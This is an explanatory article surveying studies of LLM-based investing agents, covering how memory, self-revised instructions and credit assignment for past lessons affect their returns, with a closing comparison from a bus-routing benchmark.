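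Caution did not protect two older investing agents, FinAgent and FinMem, when the market fell. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested them on data from 2004 to 2024 using the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of a safe investment by how much the return fluctuates. In years when the market rose by at least 20%, buy-and-hold scored 0.61, FinAgent 0.12 and FinMem −0.19. In years when it fell by at least 20%, buy-and-hold scored −0.28, FinAgent −0.38 and FinMem −0.97. Only 2008 clearly meets the second condition, so the figures for falling markets probably describe a single crisis.

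FinMem, which keeps a layered memory of past events, did worse than FinAgent in both kinds of year. But it traded far more and paid five to nine times as much in commission relative to its results, so the comparison can't show that its memory caused the worse performance.

### Do memories of past trades make it worse?

A better comparison is between two accounts run by the same model, one with memory and one without. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for five models trading with simulated money in live markets from 13 April to 13 May 2026. With memory, all five had smaller losses in their worst periods, but three earned less overall.

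Qwen3-Max had the largest difference, earning 0.33% with memory and 6.83% without. Without memory, the model bought the cryptocurrency SOL, which was rising strongly in early May. With memory, it kept retrieving rules it had written earlier, such as holding a slightly losing position until good news arrived, and it stayed with a different currency. Experience seems to have hurt the model's returns, but there was only one pair of accounts per model, so part of the 6.5-point gap could be luck. Wang found that two runs of the same model on the same market, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, although over a longer period.

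Agents can also rewrite their own instructions after seeing how their trades turned out. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveTrade*, compared such agents with ones whose instructions stayed fixed. These are the returns with GPT-5-mini:

| Method | January 2025, sideways | April 2025, sharp fall and recovery | September 2025, rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | +2.9% | −1.2% | +4.3% |
| Agent with tools, fixed instructions | +3.3% | −4.7% | +4.9% |
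| Agent with tools, revised instructions | +5.1% | −6.6% | +6.8% |
| Agent without tools, fixed instructions | +1.9% | −5.1% | +4.2% |
| Agent without tools, revised instructions | +1.8% | −7.6% | +3.8% |

In April, learning from recent trades made the agents' losses larger, whether or not they had tools. The agent with tools and fixed instructions calculated the same five measures on at least 90% of days in all three months. As the market fell, the agent that revised its instructions began to calculate the risk of extreme losses, but it still did worse. Each test lasted a month, so none of these agents had a long record of success before the fall. The larger losses in April may have come from learning too much from a few bad days, rather than from being stuck in an old habit.

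Trading agents also struggle to identify which of their memories are useful. Many credit a memory when a decision that used it turns out well. Wu, Cai and Wang (2026), in *MemTrial*, found that this credit closely followed the market, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In another case of superstitious learning, a lesson that the agent happened to retrieve before a rally looked valuable regardless of its content.

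A longer record hardly helped. After ten years of simulated monthly decisions, in a test with lessons of known quality and moderate influence, the correlation between a lesson's credit and its real quality was only 0.08. Wu and colleagues ranked the lessons much better by drafting each decision several times, with and without particular memories, and comparing the drafts on the same day. All the drafts faced the same market, so its movements cancelled out.

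On two benchmarks with real prices, every agent that learned from experience did worse than dividing the money equally among the assets. The agents without memory fell short by a similar amount, so experience didn't cause most of the shortfall. History may be more of a problem for systems that combine several trading agents. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) argues that the usual methods for weighting agents are slow to reduce the weight of one that did well early on.

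Outdated experience can still be better than none. *LongBusBench* (2026) simulates bus routes on which conditions change without notice after the first hour and return to normal four hours later. A language model that had live data but started from an outdated recommendation kept passengers waiting 22.8% longer than a system that learned from the live data. But across seven kinds of disruption, even badly tuned programs for spacing out the buses worked better than letting them bunch together.
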